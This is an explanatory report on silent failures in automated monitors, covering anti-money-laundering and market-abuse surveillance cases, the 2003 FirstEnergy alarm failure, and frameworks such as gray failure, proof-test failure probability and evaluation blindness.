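# Silent failures in automated monitoring systems: detection and accountability

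## How an automated monitor works

An automated monitor is software that watches a stream of activity and raises alerts about some of it. Banks use monitors to find money laundering in payments, exchanges and brokers use them to find market abuse in trades, and AI companies use them to check what their models do and what people ask of them. Usually nobody looks at the activity a monitor doesn't flag, because monitors are meant to spare people that work. A monitor can therefore stop doing its job while its operator sees nothing wrong, which is called a silent failure.

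Bank payments are a good first example because US law sets out what a bank must report and regulators publish how they expect a monitor to work.

### What the law asks for

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate, and it usually requires moving money through a financial firm. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires those firms to keep records and report suspicious activity. The main report is the suspicious activity report (called a suspicious transaction report in some countries), which a firm must file with the authorities when it suspects crime. US firms file with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN, in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), counted 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.7 million the year before. Police, tax investigators and regulators at 464 agencies can search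 them.

The legal test for banks stands in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose. Regulators accept that no bank will catch everything. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, says so outright and directs examiners towards the bank's process for finding and reporting suspicious activity. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal banking regulators agree on common standards.)

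Market-abuse surveillance protects the fairness of prices. Insider dealing is trading on confidential information that would move a price, and market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that gives a false picture of supply, demand or price. In the UK, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Prevention and detection of market abuse*, requires trading venues and the firms that arrange or execute trades to maintain effective systems for detecting both. They must notify the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) without delay when there are "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, the test given in the FCA's *How to report suspected market abuse as a firm or trading venue*. The duty covers orders as well as completed trades. A monitor that checked only completed trades would miss a manipulator who places large orders and cancels them.

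### One payment, from data feed to report

Legal 500's overview *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes a hypothetical domestic equipment distributor that starts to receive payments from unrelated overseas companies and quickly sends the money on to recipients with no link to its business. Suppose one of the incoming payments is for $40,000.

The bank's core processing system records the payment, and a data feed copies the record to the monitor. The feed can carry deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, recommends adding customer details, internal reference lists and, where the risk justifies it, data such as the customer's device and internet address. The feed also has to attach the payment to the right customer. Later stages of the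 monitor cannot make up for a record that never arrives.

Next, the monitor evaluates the payment. A written rule for this pattern might look for any business account that receives a foreign transfer and sends out at least 80% of it within two days. A trained model would instead combine many features of the payment and the customer into a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The monitor then raises an alert only if the signal reaches a threshold set by the bank's management. The distributor's payment would raise an alert if the rule applied to transfers from $25,000, but not if it applied only to those above $50,000. The FFIEC manual gives an example of a badly placed threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some criminals split their cash into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. A filter for structuring that triggers only above $10,000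 a day would miss much of it, because people who structure tend to stay slightly under that amount.

An alert goes into a queue for review and is not an accusation. An analyst compares the payment with the bank's records of the customer's stated business, usual counterparties and past transfers. If the analyst finds a good explanation, such as the distributor having bought an export firm, the alert is closed. Otherwise, the case goes to a person or committee with the authority to decide whether to file a report. The FFIEC manual describes that decision as inherently subjective and tells banks to record their reasons for filing or not filing. But John Court of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, told a House subcommittee that FinCEN had clarified in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026). If a bank stops documenting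 these decisions, anyone who later checks its closed cases has less information to work with.

If the bank files a report, it must do so within 30 days of detecting facts that may justify one, or within 60 days if it cannot yet name a suspect. This period starts when a reviewer examines the payment and finds it suspicious, not when the system raises the alert. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and it must not tell the distributor about the report.

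Legal 500 suggests a test that follows the same path. The tester picks some transactions and checks, for each one, whether the data entered the system, the intended rule operated, someone reviewed the alert, and the findings reached the person who decides. If any of these steps did not happen, the control failed for that transaction, even if the software ran all day without an error.

### Four outcomes, and which of them the operator sees

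A payment is either truly suspicious or not, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes: a true alert, a false alarm, a missed case (a false negative) and a correct silence. The table shows these outcomes for an imaginary bank that handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are truly suspicious.

| | Truly suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor flags it | 400 true alerts | 4,600 false alarms | 5,000 |
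| Monitor stays silent | 600 missed cases | 994,400 correct silences | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 400 / 5,000 = 8%. Recall is the share of all true cases that the monitor flags, here 400 / 1,000 = 40%.

Overall accuracy, the share of payments that the monitor classifies correctly, is 99.48%. This figure means almost nothing, because true cases are so rare that a monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.9%. The table's rate of one true case per thousand payments is realistic, and *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a paper on machine learning for phone-based payments, works with about the same rate. The paper argues that at this rate a popular summary score called ROC-AUC (roughly, how reliably a model ranks a true case above an innocent one) is a poor guide, since a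 model can do well on it and still overwhelm its analysts with false alarms. The paper therefore also measures alerts per 10,000 transactions, which would be 50 in the table, and recall at about 90% precision. The second measure is very strict. To reach 90% precision with 400 true alerts, the imaginary bank could raise only 44 false alarms among 999,000 innocent payments, and it now raises 4,600.

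Lowering a threshold normally raises recall and reduces precision. Each extra alert takes up an analyst's time, so no bank can flag everything. The Wolfsberg Group argues that a system aiming for 100% recall would probably be ineffective.

Suppose the bank's analysts judge every alert correctly. They see 5,000 alerts, close 4,600 of them and file 400 reports. The 600 missed cases are among the 995,000 payments that nobody opened. The bank can therefore calculate precision from its own records, but not recall, which depends on the number of missed cases. If there were 10,000 suspicious payments instead of 1,000, the analysts could still see the same 5,000 alerts and file the same 400 reports, but recall would be 4%.

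According to the Wolfsberg Group, banks judge their monitors by measures such as alert volumes, the ratio of alerts to reports, and the number of known warning signs the rules cover. The group criticizes these measures for rewarding quantity over usefulness. For anyone worried about missed cases, a more basic problem is that volumes and ratios contain no information about them.

### Ground truth

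Filling in the bottom row requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer about a case, established independently of the monitor. Some fields get it with almost no effort. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) points out that when a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder complains about purchases they never made. Nobody makes a similar complaint about money laundering, and the paper concludes that real financial data contains no good ground truth for it. It therefore releases artificial transactions in which the laundering accounts are known from the start. These help researchers compare methods but can't show how much laundering a particular bank missed.

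A filed report is not ground truth either. *AMLgentex* (2025), another project that generates artificial laundering data, notes that transactions reported to the authorities are not always confirmed laundering. Investigators can also make the opposite error and wrongly close a case that the monitor rightly flagged. Even the 8% precision in the table is therefore an estimate, because it depends on the perfect analysts assumed above, who do not exist.

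Real figures also fail to measure missed cases. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 US banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly four reports for every hundred alerts. That ratio can't be read as a precision of 4%, because some reports begin with an employee's tip or a police inquiry and never pass through the monitor, and a report records a suspicion that may be wrong. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The institute campaigns for fewer low-value reports, and this figure probably understates their use, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, and says that 11.7% of the investigations opened that year by the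 criminal arm of the US tax service originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, though FinCEN has its own reasons to present the data as valuable.

Published recall figures therefore need particular care. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* defines recall against all *known* instances of suspicious activity, the only version a bank can calculate. Suppose that staff tips and police inquiries reveal 100 of the 600 missed cases in the table. The bank then knows of 500 true cases, 400 of which its monitor flagged. It can honestly report a recall of 80% when the real figure is 40%.

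### Written rules, trained models and the thing monitored

Some monitors consist of written rules. A person decides which pattern deserves attention and sets the thresholds, and anyone with access can read the rule and see why it did or did not fire. Other monitors are trained models, which learn how to score cases from data. Supervised models learn from past cases with known outcomes, while unsupervised models look for unusual patterns without known outcomes to learn from. The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining rules with both kinds of model. It says that for an analyst, the reason for a rule's alert is clear but blunt, whereas a model's alert comes from many factors at once and needs explaining.

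Supervised training also raises the problem of ground truth again. If the past cases are mostly reports that an older monitor prompted, the new model learns to find the same kinds of cases the older one found. Banks can reduce this problem by adding cases from other sources, such as manual investigations and law-enforcement orders.

Regulators can treat rule-based and statistical monitors differently. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risk of errors in models. The new guidance, set out in *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. It covers a conventional statistical scoring model but not a simple written rule, and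 it is not binding even where it applies.

The distinction between the monitor and the thing it monitors matters more for the rest of this report. At a bank, the two are easy to tell apart. The distributor may be laundering money, and the software may be failing to detect it, and these problems have different remedies. When an AI company monitors a deployed model, the thing monitored is also software, and the monitor may be a second trained model. Either can go wrong while the other works as intended, and faults that a model learned in training differ from errors in a written rule.

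### Who checks the monitor

The team that owns a monitor is the first to check it. This team runs the monitor, maintains its data feeds and adjusts its thresholds, and banks call it the first line of defence. The second line is a compliance or risk function outside that team. According to the Wolfsberg Group, it includes specialists who validate a model's design, data and thresholds, and assurance staff who test whether controls meet the bank's own standards. Internal audit is the third line and separately reviews the whole arrangement, including how staff handle alerts.

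US law already requires independent testing of anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN (2026) kept it as one of four core pillars in its April proposal, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' programme rules as proposals in late October. Banks accept the need for independent testing but complain about how it is done. The Wolfsberg Group says overlapping reviews can extend the time needed to introduce a new model from weeks to months, during which the bank lacks any detection the model would have added.

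Outside examiners from the regulators come last and test a sample of accounts and decisions. Following the procedures in the FFIEC manual, they consider the quality and extent of earlier reviews by audit or other independent parties when choosing the sample and its size. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an audit that looks better than it was could weaken the outside check as well. Knowing how law enforcement ultimately uses the reports would help examiners judge a monitor's output, but according to Court, they are not permitted to know this.

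## What makes a monitoring failure silent

A monitoring failure is silent when the monitor no longer does its job and nothing its operators look at shows this. The operators are the people who run the monitor and rely on its alerts from day to day, which at a bank means the first line of defence.

A silent failure is a state, so it has a start, an end and a duration. "No longer" has to include "never", because a rule written wrongly on the first day protects the bank no better than one that broke last week. The monitor also needs a stated job. No bank expects its monitor to catch every suspicious payment, so the imaginary bank's recall of 40% doesn't prove that its monitor has failed. But if the bank meant every foreign transfer to pass through a rule and only half of them do, the monitor has failed, whatever its recall was before. Finally, the definition depends on what the operator looks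 at, so a failure that only produces an error message in a log file nobody opens is still silent.

### Losing half the data feed

Suppose the imaginary bank loses half of its data feed, and the loss falls evenly on suspicious and innocent payments.

| | Full feed | Half the feed lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments the bank handles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payments that reach the monitor | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
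| Alerts | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| True alerts | 400 | 200 |
| Missed cases | 600 | 800 |
| Precision | 8% | 8% |
| Recall | 40% | 20% |

Recall has halved, but precision is still 200 / 2,500 = 8%. The remaining alerts are as good as before, and the same share of them leads to a report, so the bank can't detect the loss from any quality measure it computes on its alerts.

The number of alerts does fall, and an operator who watches the daily count would probably notice if it suddenly halved. A smaller loss is harder to spot. If the bank loses 2% of the feed, alerts drop from 5,000 to 4,900, which could be ordinary variation. Growth can also hide a large loss. If the number of payments doubles while the bank loses half the feed, the bank still gets 5,000 alerts.

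Losing part of a feed can look like an improvement if that part produced a larger share of the false alarms than of the true alerts. Suppose the missing half of the feed used to produce 3,400 of the false alarms and only 100 of the true alerts. The monitor now raises 1,500 alerts, of which 300 are true, and precision rises from 8% to 20%.

Coverage, the share of relevant activity that reaches a working check, would show the problem directly because it has dropped from 100% to 50%. To calculate it, the bank needs a payment count from a source other than the monitor, such as its core processing system. Police inquiries and tips from staff would also help, but more slowly. If they again reveal one in six of the missed cases, the bank's measured recall falls from 80% to 60% once they have come in.

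### Missed cases, outages and known faults

Working monitors often miss cases even when they receive all their data, so a single missed case is not in itself a silent failure. A silent failure usually causes more missed cases, but it can exist for a while without causing any, like a dead battery in a smoke detector before there is a fire.

In a visible outage, the monitor stops and the operator knows it. *Loss of Monitoring due to a “Half Failed” High Availability Switch Pair* (Hatch, 2023), a presentation for the US grid operator PJM, describes such an outage at an electricity company. An incomplete switchover between firewalls interrupted the data behind the control-room displays, and the company lost its monitoring for more than 30 minutes. The operators saw that their screens had frozen, so the company switched to a backup control centre.

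Some failures persist although people know about them. Suppose a bank's testers review payments that scored too low for an alert, find suspicious ones and tell the managers, who leave the threshold unchanged because they have no analysts to spare. The monitor keeps missing the same cases, but the failure is no longer silent, because the managers have decided to accept it. The bank needs someone with the authority and budget to change the threshold; better testing would not help, since the testing already worked.

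### Silent to whom?

The managers in that example know about the fault, but the regulator may not. A failure can be silent to one group and obvious to another, so it helps to ask separately whether each group knows about it.

A monitoring failure can be silent to the operator even when testers know about it. For example, a validation team that compares payment counts might find that half of the feed is missing while the analysts work through their queue as usual. The failure stays silent to the operator until the team reports it.

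The regulator sees even less. A bank that files 200 reports where it used to file 400 may simply have fewer suspicious customers.

How much the people affected can see varies by field. A customer whose rented server loses its network connection finds out quickly. A fraud victim knows about the fraud but cannot know that the proceeds went through a bank whose monitor should have flagged them.

The definition centers on the operator because the operator can repair the monitor or use other checks in the meantime. However, outsiders often reveal the failure, and three formal accounts of hidden failure differ largely in how much they rely on outsiders to do so.

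### Gray failure in cloud systems

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. It uses "gray failure" for faults too subtle to detect quickly, such as a network switch that drops data at random but keeps running. Huang and colleagues report from their own experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but give no count. In 2024, Li and Huang were still presenting new Azure case studies under the same title.

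The central concept is differential observability, which means that a system looks healthy from one position and broken from another. In Huang and colleagues' model, a system provides a service to an "app", which can be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health and a reactor makes repairs. A gray failure occurs when at least one app sees the system as unhealthy while the observer sees it as healthy.

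In one example, Azure customers rented virtual machines, which are simulated computers on shared servers. Some of these machines had severe network problems, caused for instance by a driver bug. Azure's failure detector relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a machine is running. But the heartbeat went through a program on the same physical server and never used the faulty network connection. The detector therefore recorded the machines as healthy, and no repair began until a customer complained.

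Crossing the two points of view gives four combinations:

| | App observes no problem | App observes a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observer finds the system healthy | No failure | Gray failure |
| Observer finds a fault | Early warning, or a false positive | Crash or other open failure |

Banks can have a monitoring failure that neither people nor software detect. If a bank's money-laundering monitor loses half its data feed, the analysts who use it receive fewer alerts of the same quality and may not notice the loss. The software that checks whether the monitor is running may not detect it either. Huang and colleagues would then count the loss as "no failure at all".

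The paper qualifies this elsewhere, allowing that a system in this state may have a minor latent fault, which typically grows into a gray failure and then a complete one. Its standard example is a memory leak, in which a program holds on to more and more memory until it crashes. A broken data feed, however, may never get worse. It can stay half broken for years without harming anyone in a way they could trace to the monitor. The paper's account works for services whose users receive something they can judge, but a monitor's usual output is the absence of an alert, which looks the same whether or not it is correct.

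Their advice on detection applies better here. They found that many gray failures could be detected only by combining observations from several components, because each component's observations were incomplete. Similarly, when the feed is lost, the core processing system has a correct count of payments and the monitor has a correct count of what it received, and only comparing the two counts shows that anything is wrong.

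### Dangerous undetected failures

Engineers who design emergency equipment for industrial plants face a similar problem, because the equipment does nothing visible until someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank with a separate sensor, logic unit and valve that should stop the flow if the ordinary controls overfill the tank. The tank can operate normally for years with that valve stuck open.

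The Norwegian research institute SINTEF's handbook *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) calls a failure dangerous if the equipment would not respond to a real demand. A dangerous failure is undetected if neither an automatic self-test nor a passing employee detects it, so that only a full test or a real emergency can reveal it. Equipment can also fail by shutting down the plant for no reason, but people usually notice that immediately. Similarly, analysts notice when a monitor produces a flood of false alarms, but not when it starts missing more cases.

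Engineers express the risk as an average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the equipment is broken at the moment someone needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per year and T the number of years between tests. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, the probability that the equipment has broken by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. Its average over the interval is

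(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

If λ = 0.02 a year, a breakdown occurs once every 50 years on average. The average probability of failure is then 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1% with yearly tests and 5% with a test every five years. The 5% reflects a roughly 10% chance of a breakdown during the five years, with any breakdown going unnoticed for an average of two and a half years.

For this formula, Lundteigen and Rausand assume that each test returns the equipment to a state as good as new, which means the test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test can be impractical or even dangerous.

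*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, calculates how much partial testing helps an imaginary valve. The valve has a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year and a full test every four years, which gives an average probability of failure of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to about 1.5%, if the test can find faults that account for 0.009 of the failure rate. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults are still checked only every four years. Likewise, testing one part of a monitor more often does not reveal faults that the test can't detect.

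The formula fits least well when a fault has been there since installation, because it assumes that failures occur at random times between tests. A wrongly written rule has a 100% probability of failure from the first day until someone runs a test that can find the error. If that takes five years, the rule has failed for all five, and the 5% in the example above does not apply to it. SINTEF notes that software faults exist from the moment someone writes the incorrect code, and that the main international standard, IEC 61508, includes only random hardware failures in its calculations and leaves errors of this kind to qualitative measures.

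SINTEF's method adds a separate term for faults that routine tests can't find. For example, technicians may test a gas detector by injecting gas through a test port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the openings through which real gas would enter. A bank could make the same mistake by inserting test payments directly into its monitor. The test payments would all raise alerts even if half of the real payments never reached the monitor.

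Silent failures can also be harder to discover in banks than in safety engineering. A real demand on a safety system exposes the fault, though too late to be of use. If a valve fails to close, for example, the tank overflows. A launderer's payment can pass through a broken monitor without exposing anything, so the fault may stay hidden even after hundreds of real cases.

The formula is still useful for faults that occur roughly at random, such as a feed that breaks when another team changes its software. For these faults, the expected time in a failed state is proportional to the interval between tests, provided the tests can detect the fault.

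### Evaluation blindness

The most recent of the three accounts, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), is by an independent researcher and concerns AI systems. It defines the problem in terms of M, the set of measurements that an organisation has in place. For a system in state s, the detectability δ(s, M) is 1 if at least one measurement in M falls outside its normal range, and 0 if none does. A system exhibits evaluation blindness when it is failing and δ(s, M) = 0.

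Unlike the definition of gray failure, this one doesn't require an unhappy user. If the imaginary bank measures only precision and the share of alerts that lead to reports, then δ = 0 after it loses half its feed evenly, and the definition counts the bank as blind to the loss even if no one complains. Adding a count of incoming payments would change δ to 1.

Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of blindness using M*, the set of all measurements that someone could make from the system's observable signals. Blindness is incidental if some measurement in M* would reveal the failure but nobody has put it in place, so the remedy is to add a monitor. It is structural if no measurement in M* would reveal the failure, so detecting it requires a new source of information.

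Bajaj's main example of the structural kind is a bug in a library for training language models. The software computed a wrong quantity, but the training curves looked normal. An outside contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, and Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have flagged it without such a comparison. But the paper's summary of the case also lists an audit of the affected ratios as a way to detect the bug. The software could compute those ratios from data it already had, so by Bajaj's definition a check on them seems to belong in M*, which would make the blindness incidental rather than structural.

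Most checks require some outside knowledge of what is correct. Comparing two payment counts, for example, reveals a lost feed only to someone who knows that the counts should match. Bajaj could object that an audit has to take the correct ratios from the specification. But if needing such knowledge disqualifies a check, nearly all blindness is structural. If it doesn't, the bug is a poor example of structural blindness.

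The distinction is still worth keeping, as long as people say which signals and background knowledge they are counting. Missing ground truth is a better example of structural blindness than the training bug, because no calculation on a bank's payment records alone can supply the ground truth.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The Register (2004), a technology news site, called one of the blackout's direct causes a "silent failure": a fault in the alarm software of the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. The case tests the definition because the operators had plenty of evidence that something was wrong.

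FirstEnergy's operators relied on audible and on-screen alarms to learn when important equipment changed state. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and no further alarms came through. The rest of the computer system mostly kept collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring grid companies. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, although it could have had one.

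At 14:27 a high-voltage line briefly disconnected and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators got no alarm because their alarm system had failed about 13 minutes earlier. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), telephoned to ask about the event. The operators had seen no sign of it and did not pursue the matter. When AEP called again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed its correct report, saying that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem.

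The computer support staff had a different view of events. The server that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41, and the system automatically moved its programs to a backup. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Huang and colleagues describe the same weakness in cloud systems, where designers often assume that a component either works or stops, and recovery mechanisms built on that assumption can make a subtler fault worse.

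Automatic messages alerted the support staff to the server failures, but the staff did not tell the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running. The alarm process was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether their alarms had come back.

An operator first told the support staff at 15:42 that nothing seemed to be updating. By then, FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, each after contact with an overgrown tree. The loss of a fourth just before 16:06 set off the wider collapse. FirstEnergy had not tried to disconnect demand before that moment, although the investigators' modelling indicated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout.

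The operators went about 88 minutes without recognising the problem, but only the first 18, up to AEP's first call, fit the definition of a silent failure well. Even that is uncertain, because one operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, though the operator may have added it later. AEP's call told the operators of an event that their alarms should have reported. One missed event did not prove that the alarms had failed, but it was a good reason to check. For the remaining 70 minutes, the problem went unrecognised partly because people discounted what they heard.

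Gaps in FirstEnergy's procedures and testing help explain the failure to check. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, found that the company lacked procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, adds that the company ran no periodic diagnostics on the alarm software. With better communication alone, the support staff would therefore still have been unaware of the fault for at least 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54.

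The three formal accounts do not fit the case equally well. If the operators are the users of the alarm software, a gray failure began only when they noticed a problem with it, by which time the silence was nearly over. Under Bajaj's definition, by contrast, δ was 1 because one measurement was outside its normal range: paper charts in the control room drew flat lines after both servers failed. There is no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

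Safety engineering gives the most practical answer. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, so the formula λT/2 roughly fit the problem, but the company ran no periodic tests and so had no test interval T to put into it. A test alarm every ten minutes would have limited the undetected period to ten minutes at most and five on average, if each test had passed through the same software as the real alarms and someone had been responsible for noticing when it did not arrive.

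## Missing data and faulty detection logic

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped completely. Financial firms often have a harder problem, in which their monitors keep running and raising alerts but miss some activity, either because it never reaches a check or because the check's logic can't trigger an alert.

A firm has to work out its coverage separately for each rule, because different rules need different data. For example, a trade can reach the monitor and still not be properly checked for insider dealing because the data needed for that check is missing.

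### Rules that cannot fire

The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter for trading firms, describes three unnamed firms whose market-abuse monitors failed for years. Firm A bought its monitor from an outside supplier. The insider-dealing rule raised an alert only if there was both a significant price move and a news release, which is reasonable, since insiders trade ahead of news. But nobody had switched on the news feed, so the rule could not raise an alert whatever the price did. Firm A did not do the testing that would have shown this.

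The failure lasted more than three years. Even if Firm A had counted the trades entering the monitor and found none missing, it would still have had no coverage for insider dealing. It learned of the failure only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

Firm B built its own model for corporate bonds. It meant the model to raise an alert whenever a bond's price moved by at least X% within a set period after a trade. A coding mistake added another condition: the firm also had to trade the bond on the day the price moved. The FCA illustrates this with a client who buys on day T, followed by a price rise of X + 3% on day T+2. If X is 5%, the example runs as follows:

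1. On Monday, a client buys the bond through Firm B.
2. On Wednesday, the price rises by 8%. This is above the 5% threshold and within the period that the rule covers.
3. The intended rule compares Monday's purchase with Wednesday's price and raises an alert.
4. The rule as coded also looks for a trade by Firm B in the same bond on Wednesday. If it finds one, it raises the alert. If it finds none, it stays silent, although the client's purchase is just as suspicious.

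The mistake hardly matters for a bond that Firm B trades every day. If the firm trades a bond on a share p of days, and those days are unrelated to price moves, the faulty rule raises a share p of the alerts it should. That is 95% for a bond the firm trades on 19 days out of 20, but only 10% for one it trades on one day in ten. The rule probably missed fewer alerts than this, because large price moves tend to attract trading.

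The extra condition in Firm B's rule could remove alerts but not add any. The correct rule would also have raised every alert the analysts saw, so they could not have found the fault by reviewing alerts. The alerts came in reasonable numbers, and some led to reports to the regulator. The fault went unnoticed for several years, until trading staff passed on a suspicion of their own and the compliance team could find no matching alert.

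Coinbase Europe, an Irish subsidiary of the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had a similar problem that affected far more transactions. A US sister company, Coinbase Inc., ran its monitor. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), the monitor had 21 rules. Five of them compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction (roughly, the account numbers on a public ledger) with lists of addresses that Coinbase associated with high-risk activity. Three errors, all dating from October 2020, stopped these five rules from matching some transactions to the listed addresses, while the other 16 rules worked.

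Irish money-laundering law began to apply to Coinbase Europe on 23 April 2021. From then until 29 April 2022, the errors affected 30,442,437 transactions worth about €176 billion, or 31% of the company's total. The other 16 rules still applied to these transactions. Even if the five faulty rules missed all of them, only about 7% of the individual checks failed (5/21 × 31%), but those were the checks meant to catch dealings with known high-risk addresses.

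Coinbase Inc. found one error in August 2021, after about ten months, and the other two in April 2022, after about 17 months. Banking Dive reported that Coinbase said it found the errors while testing its compliance systems, but according to the Central Bank's notice, the April discoveries came during a review by an outside party. Finding the first error evidently did not lead staff to the other two, although all three affected the same group of rules.

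In a statement reported by the journalist Muvija M, the company described the faults as coding errors and said it fixed them within two to three weeks of detection. The fixes applied only to new transactions, so Coinbase Inc. had to carry out a lookback, a review of past activity with a corrected monitor. By the end of August 2022 it had run the five rules again, and 184,790 transactions needed further review. That review did not start until May 2023 and ended in March 2025, almost three years after the last fix. It led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about one for every 11,000 affected transactions. The lookback was a much bigger job than correcting the code because it included the investigations that staff would have done at the time if the alerts had worked.

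### Feeds that never arrive

Firm C, the third firm in the FCA's newsletter, gave clients direct access to certain trading venues. Some clients traded on one of these venues without going through Firm C's own systems, an arrangement called sponsored access. A separate feed recorded their orders and trades, and for several years Firm C wrongly believed it had arranged to send all of this data to its monitor every day. The firm's other orders reached the monitor and produced alerts as usual. The FCA does not report how Firm C discovered the gap, but adds that other firms have had similar ones.

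JPMorgan's US securities business had a much larger gap of this kind, according to *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024) by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. From 2014 to 2021, the firm failed to monitor billions of order messages on one US exchange, more than 99% of its total there. JPMorgan said most of these came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access. Gaps of varying sizes affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide.

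A firm may not notice that its monitoring system is missing 99% of messages if a few algorithmic traders generate nearly all of them. The remaining 1% can still include most of the firm's clients, and their trading can produce a normal-looking flow of alerts.

JPMorgan had a suitable check for missing data. Every quarter, it compared the records in some of its surveillance systems with their sources. But it excluded feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The fault was in JPMorgan's own configuration of the feeds, so the exchanges' reliability made no difference.

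JPMorgan discovered gaps in its trade monitoring in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange. Nine months earlier, it had told the CFTC that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. A list of connected exchanges doesn't show how much of the trading on each one reaches the monitoring system.

### Records lost between systems

At Metro Bank, a UK retail bank, most payments reached the monitor. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the missing ones to a mismatch in dates. The monitor needed linked records for the customer, the account and each transaction, and it rejected a transaction if it did not hold the account record.

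The fault appeared when a customer opened an account and used it on the same day. The bank's database stamped the new account record with the day after processing, but the program that prepared the daily feed looked for records stamped with the day before. The program therefore never sent the account record. When it sent the customer's payments, the monitor rejected them because it had no record of the account.

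The monitor kept rejecting an account's payments until the account record was updated. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.7 million transactions, or roughly 280 per account, far more than a customer would make on the day the account opened. The monitor also couldn't load transactions from past dates, so updating the record did not recover the payments it had already rejected.

Metro Bank launched the monitor in June 2016 and found the date error in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to a different system. By December 2020, the monitor had rejected at least 60.5 million of about a billion transactions, or 6%, for all causes combined. For 13.8 million of these rejections, the bank could not fully separate those caused by the date error from those with other causes.

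This failure left more traces than Firm B's. The rejected records piled up in folders, and junior staff investigated them in 2017 and 2018. But the folders also held the bank's internal bookkeeping entries, which needed no monitoring, so nobody could tell how many customer payments had been rejected. Two staff papers from spring 2018 put the rejected share of transactions at 10.8% and about 26%. One paper warned that a record that failed to leave the database "may fail silently". The paper presented this as a theoretical possibility, but account records had been failing this way for almost two years. Staff knew that records were being rejected, and senior managers had heard about it, but the cause went undetected.

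The bookkeeping entries also kept Metro Bank from seeing that its repair had worked. After the bank corrected the date error in July 2019, rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 that month to 438 in August. The bank learned this only after December 2020, when it removed the internal entries from the feed and began a daily comparison of records sent and received.

Metro Bank's lookback also had a coding error, which left out some of the affected customers until an internal audit found them. Correcting it added 4,946 alerts to the original 10,162, so the bank would otherwise have missed about a third of the total. The lookback produced 153 new suspicious activity reports. The bank had filed 1,403 reports on customers in the lookback before it began, so it had identified some of them despite the gap.

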